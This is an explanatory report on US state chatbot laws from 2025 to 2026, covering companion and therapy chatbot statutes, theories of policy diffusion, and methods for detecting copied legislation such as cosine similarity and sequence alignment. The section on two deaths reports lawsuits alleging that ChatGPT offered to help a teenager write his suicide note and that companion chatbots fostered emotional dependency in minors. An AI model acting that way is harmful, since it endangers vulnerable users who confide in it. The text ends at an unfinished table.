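# What US state chatbot laws reveal about how regulation spreads and whether states learn

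## What the chatbot laws are and how a policy spreads between states

Chatbot laws set rules for software that can hold a conversation with a person. Nearly all of them were passed by US states since 2025. Twelve states have a law on companion chatbots, the systems that people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners. Smaller groups of states have laws on chatbots that offer therapy, or on telling users that they are talking to a machine. Congress has passed no general chatbot law, so each legislature has decided for itself, yet many of the statutes share definitions, duties and even time intervals. They may be similar because states copied one another, learned from results, or took drafts from the same companies and advocacy groups. States may also have reacted separately to the same deaths, or adjusted to federal pressure.

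### Three kinds of law

A companion chatbot law requires the operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available, to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to keep a crisis protocol for users who talk of suicide or self-harm. In most states, it also requires the operator to give minors extra protection. A mental health chatbot law forbids or restricts offering AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist. A non-human disclosure law requires a business to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, whatever the topic.

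The disclosure laws mostly address commercial deception, while the companion and mental health laws, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, stem more from worry about other harms. Maine's disclosure law applies when a reasonable consumer might think they are talking to a person. For ordinary purchases, Utah's applies when the consumer clearly asks whether they are talking to AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.

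The categories overlap. Companion laws also require disclosure, and several forbid chatbots to pose as therapists. Four of them, in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, cover much more than companion chatbots. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that these four regulate any "conversational AI service", a publicly available system that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it was designed for relationships. Most trackers still group them with the companion laws, as does the count below.

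### The laws from 2025 to December 2026

The first state chatbot laws were about disclosure. Since 2019, California has barred using undisclosed bots to mislead people into a purchase or a vote. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists Maine, New Jersey and Utah as other states with broad chatbot disclosure laws.

In 2025 state legislators turned to AI systems that people confide in. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots, and limits on AI therapy took effect in Nevada on 1 July and in Illinois on 1 August. New York passed the first companion chatbot law as part of its budget in May. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the second, SB 243, on 13 October 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*).

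Chatbot legislation then increased sharply. By March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that follows technology law, was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). Ten more states had companion chatbot laws by the end of the summer.

| State | Bill | Became law | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | S-3008C | May 2025 | 5 November 2025 |
| California | SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
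| Washington | HB 2225 | March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Idaho | SB 1297 | around 1 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | April 2026 | 2027 |
| Georgia | SB 540 | by May 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | by May 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | 27 May 2026 | disputed |
| Colorado | – | by June 2026 | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | S 2195 | by June 2026 | 2027 |
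| Hawaii | SB 3001 | by July 2026 | by 1 September 2026 |

The dates come mainly from Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Law firms disagree about when Connecticut's chatbot duties start. Wiley says 1 October 2026, and Alston & Bird says 1 January 2027. Hinshaw's *2026 AI Compliance* lists three separate start dates for the act, which probably explains the disagreement.

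Both pioneers, California and New York, passed more laws that autumn. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Chatbot developers must now also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. On 28 October Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a bill that prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks with anyone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Between the two signings, Pennsylvania's House passed a companion-chatbot bill 133 to 70 and sent it to the state Senate (*House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2026).

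Published counts of the companion laws differ, partly because of errors and partly because of differing definitions. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, reported twelve laws enacted "in 2026" by June, but it names only eleven states, and two of those, New York and California, had acted in 2025. Eichen and Leong, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, name the same eleven. Both sources listed Hawaii's bill as still awaiting the governor's action. Alston & Bird's list, which runs through May, has eight laws and omits Nebraska's, although Troutman Pepper Locke had reported it in April. Hawaii's law was in force by 1 September, and *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the twelve states in the table.

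In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, gives a larger number. He counts fourteen "companion-chatbot or similar" laws in the first half of 2026, on top of the two from 2025. He does not name the states, but he reports that Democrats fully control six and Republicans eight. The ten states that joined the table in 2026 split into six Democratic and four Republican, so the additional laws are probably from Republican states that a stricter definition leaves out.

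New York and California were already counted among the states with chatbot laws, so their autumn laws raise only the number of statutes. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, still gave the total as twelve states on the day Hochul signed. The best figure for December 2026 is therefore twelve states with at least fourteen companion statutes (not the same fourteen as Brennen's).

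Counts of mental health chatbot laws also differ, on a smaller scale. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to the 2025 laws of Illinois and Nevada, for a total of seven. Tobey and colleagues find at least eight. Their list includes Delaware and Utah, which regulates such chatbots without banning them, but omits Colorado. Together, the two lists cover nine states.

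### How a state makes and enforces a law

A bill needs a majority in both chambers of a state's legislature (Nebraska has only one chamber) and then goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Arizona's legislature passed a companion bill, HB 2311, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it in June 2026. Most bills fail much earlier. About 9% of the AI bills that the Future of Privacy Forum followed in 2025 became law, according to its report *The State of State AI 2025* (2025).

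Committees and chambers amend a bill as it moves through the legislature, and the record usually preserves each version. New York marks amended printings with letters. Its October law was Senate bill 9051B and Assembly bill 10379C, so the Senate's text had gone through two amended printings and the Assembly's through three. Comparing these versions can show whether a phrase was in the first draft or was added later, perhaps after lobbying or a vote in a neighbouring state.

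Legislators with little time and small staffs have good reason to start from a text that another state has already passed. Many legislatures meet for only part of the year, and Oregon's constitution limits its sessions in even-numbered years to 35 days. Oregon's companion chatbot bill passed the Senate 26 to 1 and cleared the House days before the session ended on 9 March (Settra, 2026, *The Framework Newsletter 3.06.2026*). Most states' sessions had finished by July 2026, so a cluster of spring signatures would be normal in any busy year and is, on its own, weak evidence that states were watching each other.

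A law's duties begin on its effective date, often months after it is signed, so that companies can prepare. On 1 September 2026 only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, according to Tobey and colleagues. When Washington and Oregon acted in March, New York's law had applied for about four months and California's for less than three. California's operators will not have to file their first annual reports on crisis protocols until July 2027. Legislators in the spring of 2026 could read the earlier statutes and hear predictions about them, but there was very little evidence yet of how they worked.

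Enforcement takes two main forms. The first is a suit by the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, on the public's behalf, often treating a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice. New York's first companion law relies on the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and its second allows up to $25,000 per violation. Attorneys general can also act without a chatbot statute, as the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 did under general consumer protection law. The second form is a private right of action, which lets injured people sue. California, Oregon and Washington provide one. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists private suits as the only means of enforcing the California and Oregon laws, so officials elsewhere who want to know how those laws are working will have to look for private cases.

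### Two deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after an extended relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The case reached discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, and Character.AI settled it along with other families' suits in January 2026.

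Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had offered to help write his suicide note, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). His family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and NPR reported in September 2026 that the suit was still open.

These cases gave legislators everywhere an accessible account of what could go wrong, with a named child, a named product and a court file. More suits followed. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of 13 in March 2026. NPR's review of court records in September found at least 75 against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, though it may have counted a broader range of cases. Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023, approached Colorado lawmakers to ask for legislation. At the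 October signing in New York, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died after long exchanges with a chatbot. The stated purpose of Vermont's mental health statute, *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), is to protect people from psychological harm, "including death by suicide".

The lawsuits seem to have shaped what the bills contained as well as when they appeared. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the 2026 proposals closely followed the complaints made in court, especially those about missing age checks, missing parental controls and designs that foster emotional dependency. But New York passed its first companion law three months before the Raine family sued, so that suit cannot have prompted it, though Setzer's case, which had been public for half a year by then, could have.

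### Diffusion, and a rival explanation

The hope that states learn from one another has a famous source in Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent, written when the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". People still use the metaphor. In June, MultiState called the 2026 statutes a "laboratory approach", although only two of them had taken effect by then.

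The political scientist Jack Walker made the idea measurable in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969) by ranking the states by how early each had adopted 88 programs. Larger and richer states tended to go first. Others followed states they regarded as leaders or peers, and Walker thought busy officials did this more as a rule of thumb than as a search for the best policy. In one of his examples, ten states had copied a 1931 California trade law, including its typographical errors.

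Walker described policy diffusion, in which one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another will adopt it or the form it takes there. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four mechanisms behind it by studying smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found signs of all four, with the effect of imitation fading soonest.

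Policy learning means adopting, changing or rejecting a policy because of evidence about how it worked. A legislature would be learning if it adopted a crisis protocol because referrals elsewhere had reached people, or dropped one because they had reached nobody. Imitation means copying another government's policy without such evidence. For Shipan and Volden, learners focus on the policy and its consequences, while imitators focus on the government that adopted it and want to resemble it. Learning and imitation can produce identical statutes, so researchers need more than matching text to tell them apart.

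Economic competition influences policy when a government considers the businesses or residents it might gain or lose. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town. This mechanism seems weaker for chatbots, at least in its simplest form, because California's law covers any operator that serves Californians, wherever the operator is based. A company can't avoid the law by moving its office to Nevada. A state could still hold back for fear of seeming hostile to an industry it hopes to attract.

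Coercion means that another government, usually a higher one, forces a choice or penalizes it. President Trump came close to this in December 2025 with an executive order threatening states that pass "onerous" AI laws with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. The order exempted child safety, which may have steered legislators toward chatbots and away from other AI subjects.

All four mechanisms assume that one government influences another. A common shock is an event that leads several states to act at once, each for its own reasons, without that influence. The sociologist Max Weber's classic example is people in a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without imitating one another. If the Setzer and Raine cases were a common shock, twelve states could have passed chatbot laws within fifteen months without any legislator having read another state's bill.

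This is a serious explanation for the timing of the laws, and it may be the better one, but it explains their form much less well. A child's death can put chatbots on the agenda in Boise and Providence in the same spring, but it does not explain why both states would choose the same reminder interval. All eleven laws on MultiState's June list require a reminder every three hours for at least some users, and New York's is the earliest. Eleven legislatures are unlikely to have chosen that interval independently. Either they took it from one another, or someone carried it from state to state.

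## How researchers tell copying from learning

Legislators could have chosen the same three-hour reminder for different reasons, so the shared wording does not show how the states are connected. One may take the interval from New York because it has worked there, another because New York is a state worth following, and a third because it was in a lobbyist's draft. Political scientists try to tell these cases apart by comparing the texts of laws, the order in which states passed them, and the arguments legislators made.

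Gilardi (2016) treats diffusion as a process and convergence, the degree to which states' policies become more alike, as an outcome. Growing similarity between states is therefore not itself diffusion. Diffusion can also lead a state to abandon a policy, which may leave no matching text to find.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what one would expect to see if each explanation were true. The explanations are the four mechanisms of diffusion, the common shock, and the model bill, a ready-made text that a company or advocacy group offers to several legislatures.

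| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Direction of later changes | Reasons legislators give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning | After an earlier law has produced results | May match or differ | Toward what worked and away from what failed, also in the pioneering state | Evidence of effects elsewhere |
| Imitation | Soon after a prominent or similar state acts | Close to one earlier statute, including its errors and local terms | None, or cosmetic | The other state's example |
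| Economic competition | After a rival state moves | Often a familiar text with different burdens | Toward whatever keeps or attracts business | Jobs, investment, compliance costs |
| Federal pressure | After a federal order, bill or funding threat | Follows the federal text or its exemptions | Toward what Washington tolerates | Preemption, lawsuits, lost money |
| Common shock | Bunched after the event | Same subject and vocabulary, different structure and numbers | Each state goes its own way | The event itself |
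| Model bill | Bunched around the sponsor's campaign | Close to the draft, including phrases found in no earlier statute | Toward the sponsor's aims | Uniformity, the sponsor's testimony |

The easiest test of learning is timing. A legislature that acts before any earlier law has produced results can't be relying on evidence of how that law worked, even if its staff studied the text carefully. Shipan and Volden found that imitation fades sooner than the other mechanisms they studied, so a state that adopts California's law five years later probably has a reason other than imitation.

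A state's reasons for adopting a provision are the most direct evidence of whether it copied or learned, but they are also the hardest to find, because legislators rarely explain in a bill where its provisions came from. Committee reports are more useful. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of the committees that states set up to examine AI, 31 states had created one and 18 of those had published reports, which record concerns, disagreements and motives that the final bills leave out.

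The reasons sponsors give for a bill also need some caution, because states can copy arguments as well as laws. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest (2021) studied how people in each state described smoking restrictions. They could predict some of a state's descriptions from how common the restrictions already were in the states it tended to follow. A sponsor who cites another state's good results may therefore have copied the citation along with the bill.

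### Counting shared words

A common measure of copying ignores word order altogether. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, took it from plagiarism detection. They stripped each bill of punctuation, numbers, preambles and common words such as "the" and "of", and counted how often each remaining word occurred. Cosine similarity then compares the two lists of counts, A and B:

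cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Aᵢ is the number of times word *i* occurs in the first text, and Bᵢ is the number of times it occurs in the second. The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

Take two invented clauses:

- An operator shall remind a minor every three hours.
- An operator shall clearly remind the user every three hours.

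Without "an", "a" and "the", the first clause has seven words and the second has eight, with no word repeated within either clause. They share the six words "operator", "shall", "remind", "every", "three" and "hours". The top of the fraction is 6 and the bottom is √7 × √8, or about 7.48, which gives a similarity of 0.80. That score is high, even though one clause protects only children and the other protects everybody. If the drafters had written "3 hours" and "2 hours", the cleaning step would have deleted the difference between them.

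Hansen and colleagues applied the measure to 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, including safe haven laws for abandoned infants and "stand your ground" laws on self-defence. They collected nearly 400 bills. They scored each adopting state's law against earlier statutes on a scale from 0 to 100 and kept only the score for the most similar one. They then ran a two-stage model on more than 5,700 combinations of policy, state and year. The model estimated first whether a state adopted the policy and then how closely it copied an earlier law.

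Less professional legislatures, those with short sessions, small staffs and low pay, copied more. The statistical model predicted a similarity score 20.7 points higher in New Hampshire, the least professional legislature, than in California, the most professional. With another index of professionalism, the gap was about 14 points. Staff budgets seemed to matter most, but that result lost statistical significance when the team relaxed the model's assumptions. A model bill raised similarity by about nine points. Scores also rose with the years since the first adoption, which the team takes as a sign that states settle on a common text after experimenting.

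Laws on the same subject share vocabulary no matter who wrote them, so these scores have to be compared with a baseline. The average score in the study was 63, which means a score of 60 between two chatbot laws would be very little evidence of copying. Two laws can also score high and still differ in an important way. Oklahoma's 2011 stand-your-ground law scored 88 against Florida's 2005 law, but it extended protection to people who use deadly force in the workplace.

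Hansen and Jansa (2020), in *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures*, extended the work to 18 policies and measured each one's complexity. States rewrote complex policies more than simple ones, and legislatures with few resources rewrote the complex ones about as often as well-funded legislatures did. Chatbot laws may well count as complex because they have nested definitions and exemptions. If so, the small size of Idaho's legislative staff is a poor reason to expect Idaho to copy another state's statute.

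Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that circulates such drafts. Route Fifty (2022) reported on a study in which copied bills had less impact than others. Jansa suggested this was because copying cuts short the negotiation that gives a law longer-term benefits.

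### Matching words in order

Local sequence alignment looks for stretches of text in which the same words occur in the same order. Biologists developed it to match genetic sequences. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) applied it to state bills in *Text as Policy*. They added 3 points for each matching word and subtracted 2 for each mismatch and 3 for each gap, where one text has a word that the other lacks.

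In the two invented clauses, "an operator shall" matches and scores 9 points. "Clearly" occurs only in the second clause, which lowers the total to 6, and the match on "remind" raises it to 9. "A minor" and "the user" differ in both words, which lowers the total to 5. "Every three hours" matches and adds 9, for a final score of 14.

To find the best alignment among all the possible ones, the algorithm fills in a grid with one row for each word of the first text and one column for each word of the second:

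M(i, j) = max{0, M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 3, M(i, j−1) − 3}

The value *s* is 3 if the two words match and −2 if they don't. The zero lets an alignment start anywhere, so the method can find one borrowed paragraph in two otherwise unrelated bills. The alignment score is the highest number in the grid, and tracing back from it recovers the passage. Linder and colleagues also penalize the later words of a long gap less than the first. Moving "every three hours" to the front of the second clause would leave the cosine at 0.80 but cut the alignment score from 14 to 9.

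The team had about 500,000 bills from 2008 to 2015. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computing, so they aligned each bill with the 500 most similar ones that a search engine returned. This produced about 225 million alignments, with an average score of 21.8 and only about 0.6% scoring above 100.

Researchers checked the method against tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills on the same policy. They tested how well the scores predicted that two bills shared a table. On a measure where 1 is perfect, alignment reached 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06. Pairs with alignment scores above 100 were very likely to share a table, but most pairs that shared a table scored lower. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills are connected, though a low score does little to rule out a connection.

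Each matching word scores 3 points, so a score of 100 takes at least 34 matching words. One state could therefore copy a short reminder clause verbatim from another without reaching that threshold, and anyone tracing single provisions has to read the texts to find such copying.

Pairs of bills by Republicans in different states also scored above 100 more often than pairs by Democrats (0.66% against 0.43%). Linder and colleagues attribute this to a more uniform conservative agenda, which could make bills from two Republican states look alike without direct contact.

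### Modelling when states adopt

Event history models use dates in place of wording. The researcher makes a row for every state in every year, enters 0 while the state has no law and 1 in the year it passes one, and then usually drops the state from the data. A regression estimates how the chance of a 1 depends on the state's circumstances:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × (a neighbour has already adopted) + b₂ × (unemployment rate) + …

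Here *p* is the probability that a state still without a law adopts one that year. If laws spread across borders, b₁ should be positive.

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) fitted such a model to early AI laws. Their source listed 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. Earlier adoption by a bordering state or an ideologically similar one had no significant effect. States were less likely to adopt a law when unemployment or inflation was high, and more likely to as the years passed. An extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65% lower odds of adoption.

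This is weak evidence against diffusion. The model has 15 explanatory variables and few adoptions, so it could easily miss a real influence between states. The inflation result is also doubtful, because the national rate is the same for every state in a given year, which makes its effect hard to separate from those of other national changes at the time.

The same design would work poorly for companion chatbot laws, because Parinandi and colleagues count a neighbour only if it had adopted by the previous year. Ten of the twelve states with companion chatbot laws adopted them in 2026, so the only earlier adopters for those ten would be New York and California. Of the ten, only Connecticut and Oregon share a land border with either. The data would not capture any influence of Washington's March law on the states that followed in April and May.

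A different approach is to study which kinds of states legislate at all. In a 2026 Brookings study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues examined 385 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that are associated with an outcome. Legislative activity was high in Democratic-leaning states with young populations and in high-income states with Democratic governors. It was low in Republican-leaning states and in poorer states with older populations.

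States with similar politics and budgets could produce this pattern without watching one another, so diffusion isn't the only possible explanation. But this alternative fits the chatbot laws imperfectly. Denford and colleagues list Rhode Island and Hawaii among the states with few bills on transparency, a category in which they include chatbots, yet both states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026. Perhaps the deaths created the political will, or a ready-made text saved drafting work. The study didn't compare the texts of bills, so its data can't show whether either explanation is right.

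### Boilerplate, shared sources and shared shocks

Legislatures use stock phrases, so bills on unrelated subjects can share text. A New Jersey bill on health insurance and optometrists opens with "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly of the State of New", which matches bills on any subject from states that use a similar formula. Linder and colleagues correct for this by comparing each matched passage with 1,000 randomly chosen ones and multiplying its score by one minus the average cosine similarity. A passage with a score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.4 would drop to 60. The correction works less well for language that is common in only one field, such as a standard definition of artificial intelligence.

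A shared third source is harder to account for. If two states each take their text from the same lobbyist, their statutes will match as closely as if one had copied the other. Hansen and colleagues acknowledged this problem and re-ran their analysis separately for policies with and without model bills. Less professional legislatures copied more in both groups. But the team had to find the model bills through web searches, press coverage and, in one case, a lobbyist, and could not be certain that the six policies for which they found none had none.

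State guidance on AI in schools shows how much of the similarity between states can come from a shared outside source. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Of these, 78% cited TeachAI, a nonprofit that publishes model guidance, and some reproduced its text almost word for word. Only 61 of the 5,351 references it traced were to other states. Someone who compared the state documents only with each other could easily have concluded that the states were copying their neighbours.

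Memon and colleagues also separate explicit adoption from mere reference. Wisconsin, for instance, marks material as "borrowed from" Washington, while other states list a neighbour's document among their resources. Bills seldom name their sources, but researchers can look for wording that distinguishes the possible ones. If two later statutes share a sentence that is in a circulated draft but not in the first state's law, the draft is more likely to be the source. Shared mistakes also help identify a source, as with the typographical errors that Walker found in the copies of California's trade law.

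Common shocks distort the results of event history models most. If a death linked to a chatbot gets more attention in some regions or under some kinds of government, similar states will pass laws at around the same time, and the model may overestimate how much neighbouring states influenced each other. Including a variable for the year accounts for a shock that affects every state equally, but not one that affects some states more than others.

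A shared shock can also raise text similarity scores. Legislators who respond to the same lawsuits will write about minors, suicide and emotional dependency, so the cosine similarity between their bills will rise even if they have never seen each other's work. Long identical passages and arbitrary details, such as the three-hour interval, are much harder to explain this way.

### What the studies of AI bills found

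In a 2025 Georgia Tech dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim compared the texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity was between bills from the same state, where legislators reintroduced failed bills in later sessions or filed duplicates in the same session. Bills from different states also used similar rhetoric, but reuse of text across both states and sessions was limited. Kim concludes that similarity often reflects legislative routine and signalling more than direct diffusion.

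An April 2026 conference paper, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, also found that copying between states was rare and mostly confined to definitions. It covers the same years as Kim's data and also includes more than 600 bills, so it probably draws on that data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Copying could be rare across AI legislation as a whole and still common within a narrow subject such as companion chatbots. Six hundred bills make about 180,000 pairs, and a bill on deepfakes has little to borrow from one on hiring software. Some bills don't regulate AI at all. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, classified 3,124 AI bills and found that one in four only set up task forces, studies or reports. Definitions are also an important part of a law because they determine which products it covers.

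The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University searched 1,804 state and federal bills for text from three model bills. Their study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), was released in January 2026. One model bill reportedly came from Workday, a human resources software company. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and ALEC. The researchers split each text into sentences, ignored those under ten words and scored how closely the rest matched. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences from a model bill reached a similarity score of 80%.

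Twelve bills met this test for the Lawyers' Committee draft, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's, together about 1.4% of the sample. Bills resembling Workday's draft peaked at five in 2024 and fell to one in the first months of 2025, possibly because press coverage and opposition had made it politically risky. The results depend on the threshold. A Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to Workday's draft fell short of it, while an Oklahoma bill they had missed met the threshold. The team also used only the latest version of each bill, so it would miss borrowed text that a committee had already removed.

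None of these studies traces the chatbot laws of 2026. Hansen and Jansa's data end in 2014, Linder's in 2015 and Parinandi's in 2022. Pham and colleagues stopped in mid-April 2025, weeks before New York passed the first companion law. Kim finished in August 2025, before California's governor signed SB 243. The Brookings data run to October 2025 but include no text comparison. Memon and colleagues collected school guidelines, not laws, as late as August 2026. Any comparison of the companion laws therefore has to start from the statutes and their dates.

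### Why text does not show motive

A legislature that studies another state's law, finds that it works and passes it word for word has learned from that state, even though its statute would get the highest possible copying score. A bill may also be heavily rewritten to suit an industry lobbyist or a committee chair, without drawing on any evidence from elsewhere.

Studies of enacted laws miss some learning, such as a committee's decision to drop a bill because a similar law failed elsewhere. Identical statutes can also work differently in practice, as Linder and colleagues point out, because agencies and courts apply them differently. States with the same text may therefore have different results to learn from.

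The most convincing evidence of learning is a change made in response to a specific result in another state. For example, a provision fails in one state, and legislators in another cite that failure when they repair or omit the provision. No companion chatbot law could have produced such results before November 2025, when New York's took effect.

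## How the duty to say a chatbot is not human spread

The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine is the oldest provision in the chatbot laws, so it has the longest series of versions to compare. It began as a narrow rule against deception and became a requirement that operators of companion chatbots remind users every few hours.

### From deceptive bots to a general duty

Governor Jerry Brown signed California's bot law, SB 1001, on 28 September 2018. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Siri* (2018), called it the first of its kind in the United States. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), the text of the act, makes using a bot unlawful only if the person behind it intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message and bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The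 law doesn't cover a chatbot that tells a lonely user it is human but isn't trying to sell anything or influence a vote.

Utah left out the intent requirement. Its SB 149, which came into force on 1 May 2024, created two separate duties, as the legal blog Byte Back explained in *Utah Legislature Passes Private Sector AI Bill* (2024). Businesses covered by the state's consumer protection laws had to disclose their use of AI only if the customer asked. People in occupations that need a state licence or certificate had to disclose it at the outset.

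Legislators cut back both duties within a year. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), a business has to answer only a "clear and unambiguous request". Licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in "high-risk" interactions, mainly those that collect sensitive data, such as health or financial records, or that give personal advice someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. The amendments also created a safe harbour, under which the state can't penalize a business for a disclosure violation if its AI identifies itself at the start and throughout the interaction.

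Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored both laws, said the first was too broad, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025). It covered many businesses whose use of AI was unlikely to do consumers much harm.

Maine's LD 1727 went from introduction to the governor's signature in eight weeks and became law on 12 June 2025. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars a business from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business gives clear notice. The ban applies even if the business did not mean to deceive anyone, and the customer does not have to ask whether the chatbot is human.

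The source of Maine's test is unclear. Davis Polk listed Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois and Massachusetts as considering similar bills that spring. But the reasonable consumer is a common standard in consumer protection law, and drafters in two states could easily have adopted it independently.

### On request, when misled, or always

Utah's main disclosure duty applies when a user asks, Maine's applies when a reasonable person would be misled, and New York's companion chatbot law always requires the notice.

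A duty to answer on request costs businesses the least, but it protects only people who are already suspicious, since someone who is completely deceived has no reason to ask. The reasonable-person test addresses deception better, though operators have to guess how a court would apply it. It suits companion chatbots poorly because most people who download an AI companion app know what it is. If the concern is attachment, the users most at risk may be people who haven't been misled. Requiring operators to always give notice avoids these problems, but it tells many people something they already know.

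California's companion law, SB 243, combines two of these triggers. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, while users the operator knows to be minors always get one, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Oregon also uses a reasonable-person test for users in general, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026).

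The triggers may differ less in practice than on paper. The law firm Skadden, in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), pointed out that SB 243 doesn't explain how to apply its test. It suggested that, because users can sue, companies might prefer to give the notice even where they expect many consumers to realize they are talking to software. Utah's safe harbour also encourages companies to give notice when in doubt.

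### From one notice to a repeated reminder

The three-hour reminder was in a New York bill by 13 March 2025. The New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), introduced by Assembly member Clyde Vanel, required a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The bill prescribed the wording, which described the companion as a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". Written notices had to be in bold capitals of at least 16 points.

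New York's final law kept the interval but dropped the required wording and type size. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) only requires the operator to state that the user is not communicating with a human, and the opening notice need not appear more than once a day.

Senator Kristen Gonzalez traced the law to two of her bills in a statement, the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*. The printed version of one of them, the New York State Senate's *Liability for chatbot responses* (2025), is dated 27 February 2025. It would have required all chatbots, companion or not, to carry a notice that they are not human, but it set no interval for repeating the notice, so the law's three-hour interval can't have come from that text.

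California's SB 243 dates from 30 January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors*, a summary of the original bill, mentions "regular notices" but no interval. The version of 28 March, fifteen days after Vanel's bill, required a notice for all users at the start and every three hours.

The wording is also close. Vanel's bill has "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions", and California's statute has "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions". It's unclear who borrowed from whom. California's January text may already have contained the interval, or both states may have used a third draft. It seems much less likely that the two legislatures arrived at the phrase separately within weeks.

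In July 2025 California's bill still applied the reminder to everyone, but the final law requires the three-hour reminder, which must also suggest taking a break, only for known minors. Legislators had added the reasonable-person test and separate duties toward known minors by 4 September (California Legislature, *Senate Third Reading*, 2025). New York's law was still two months from taking effect, so they can't have based the change on its results. Industry groups had told them that periodic reminders were unnecessary for general-purpose AI models, and the amendment gave the groups much of what they wanted for adult users.

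The table shows the intervals in the eleven laws that MultiState compared in June 2026. Hawaii's law came later.

| Required reminder | States |
|---|---|
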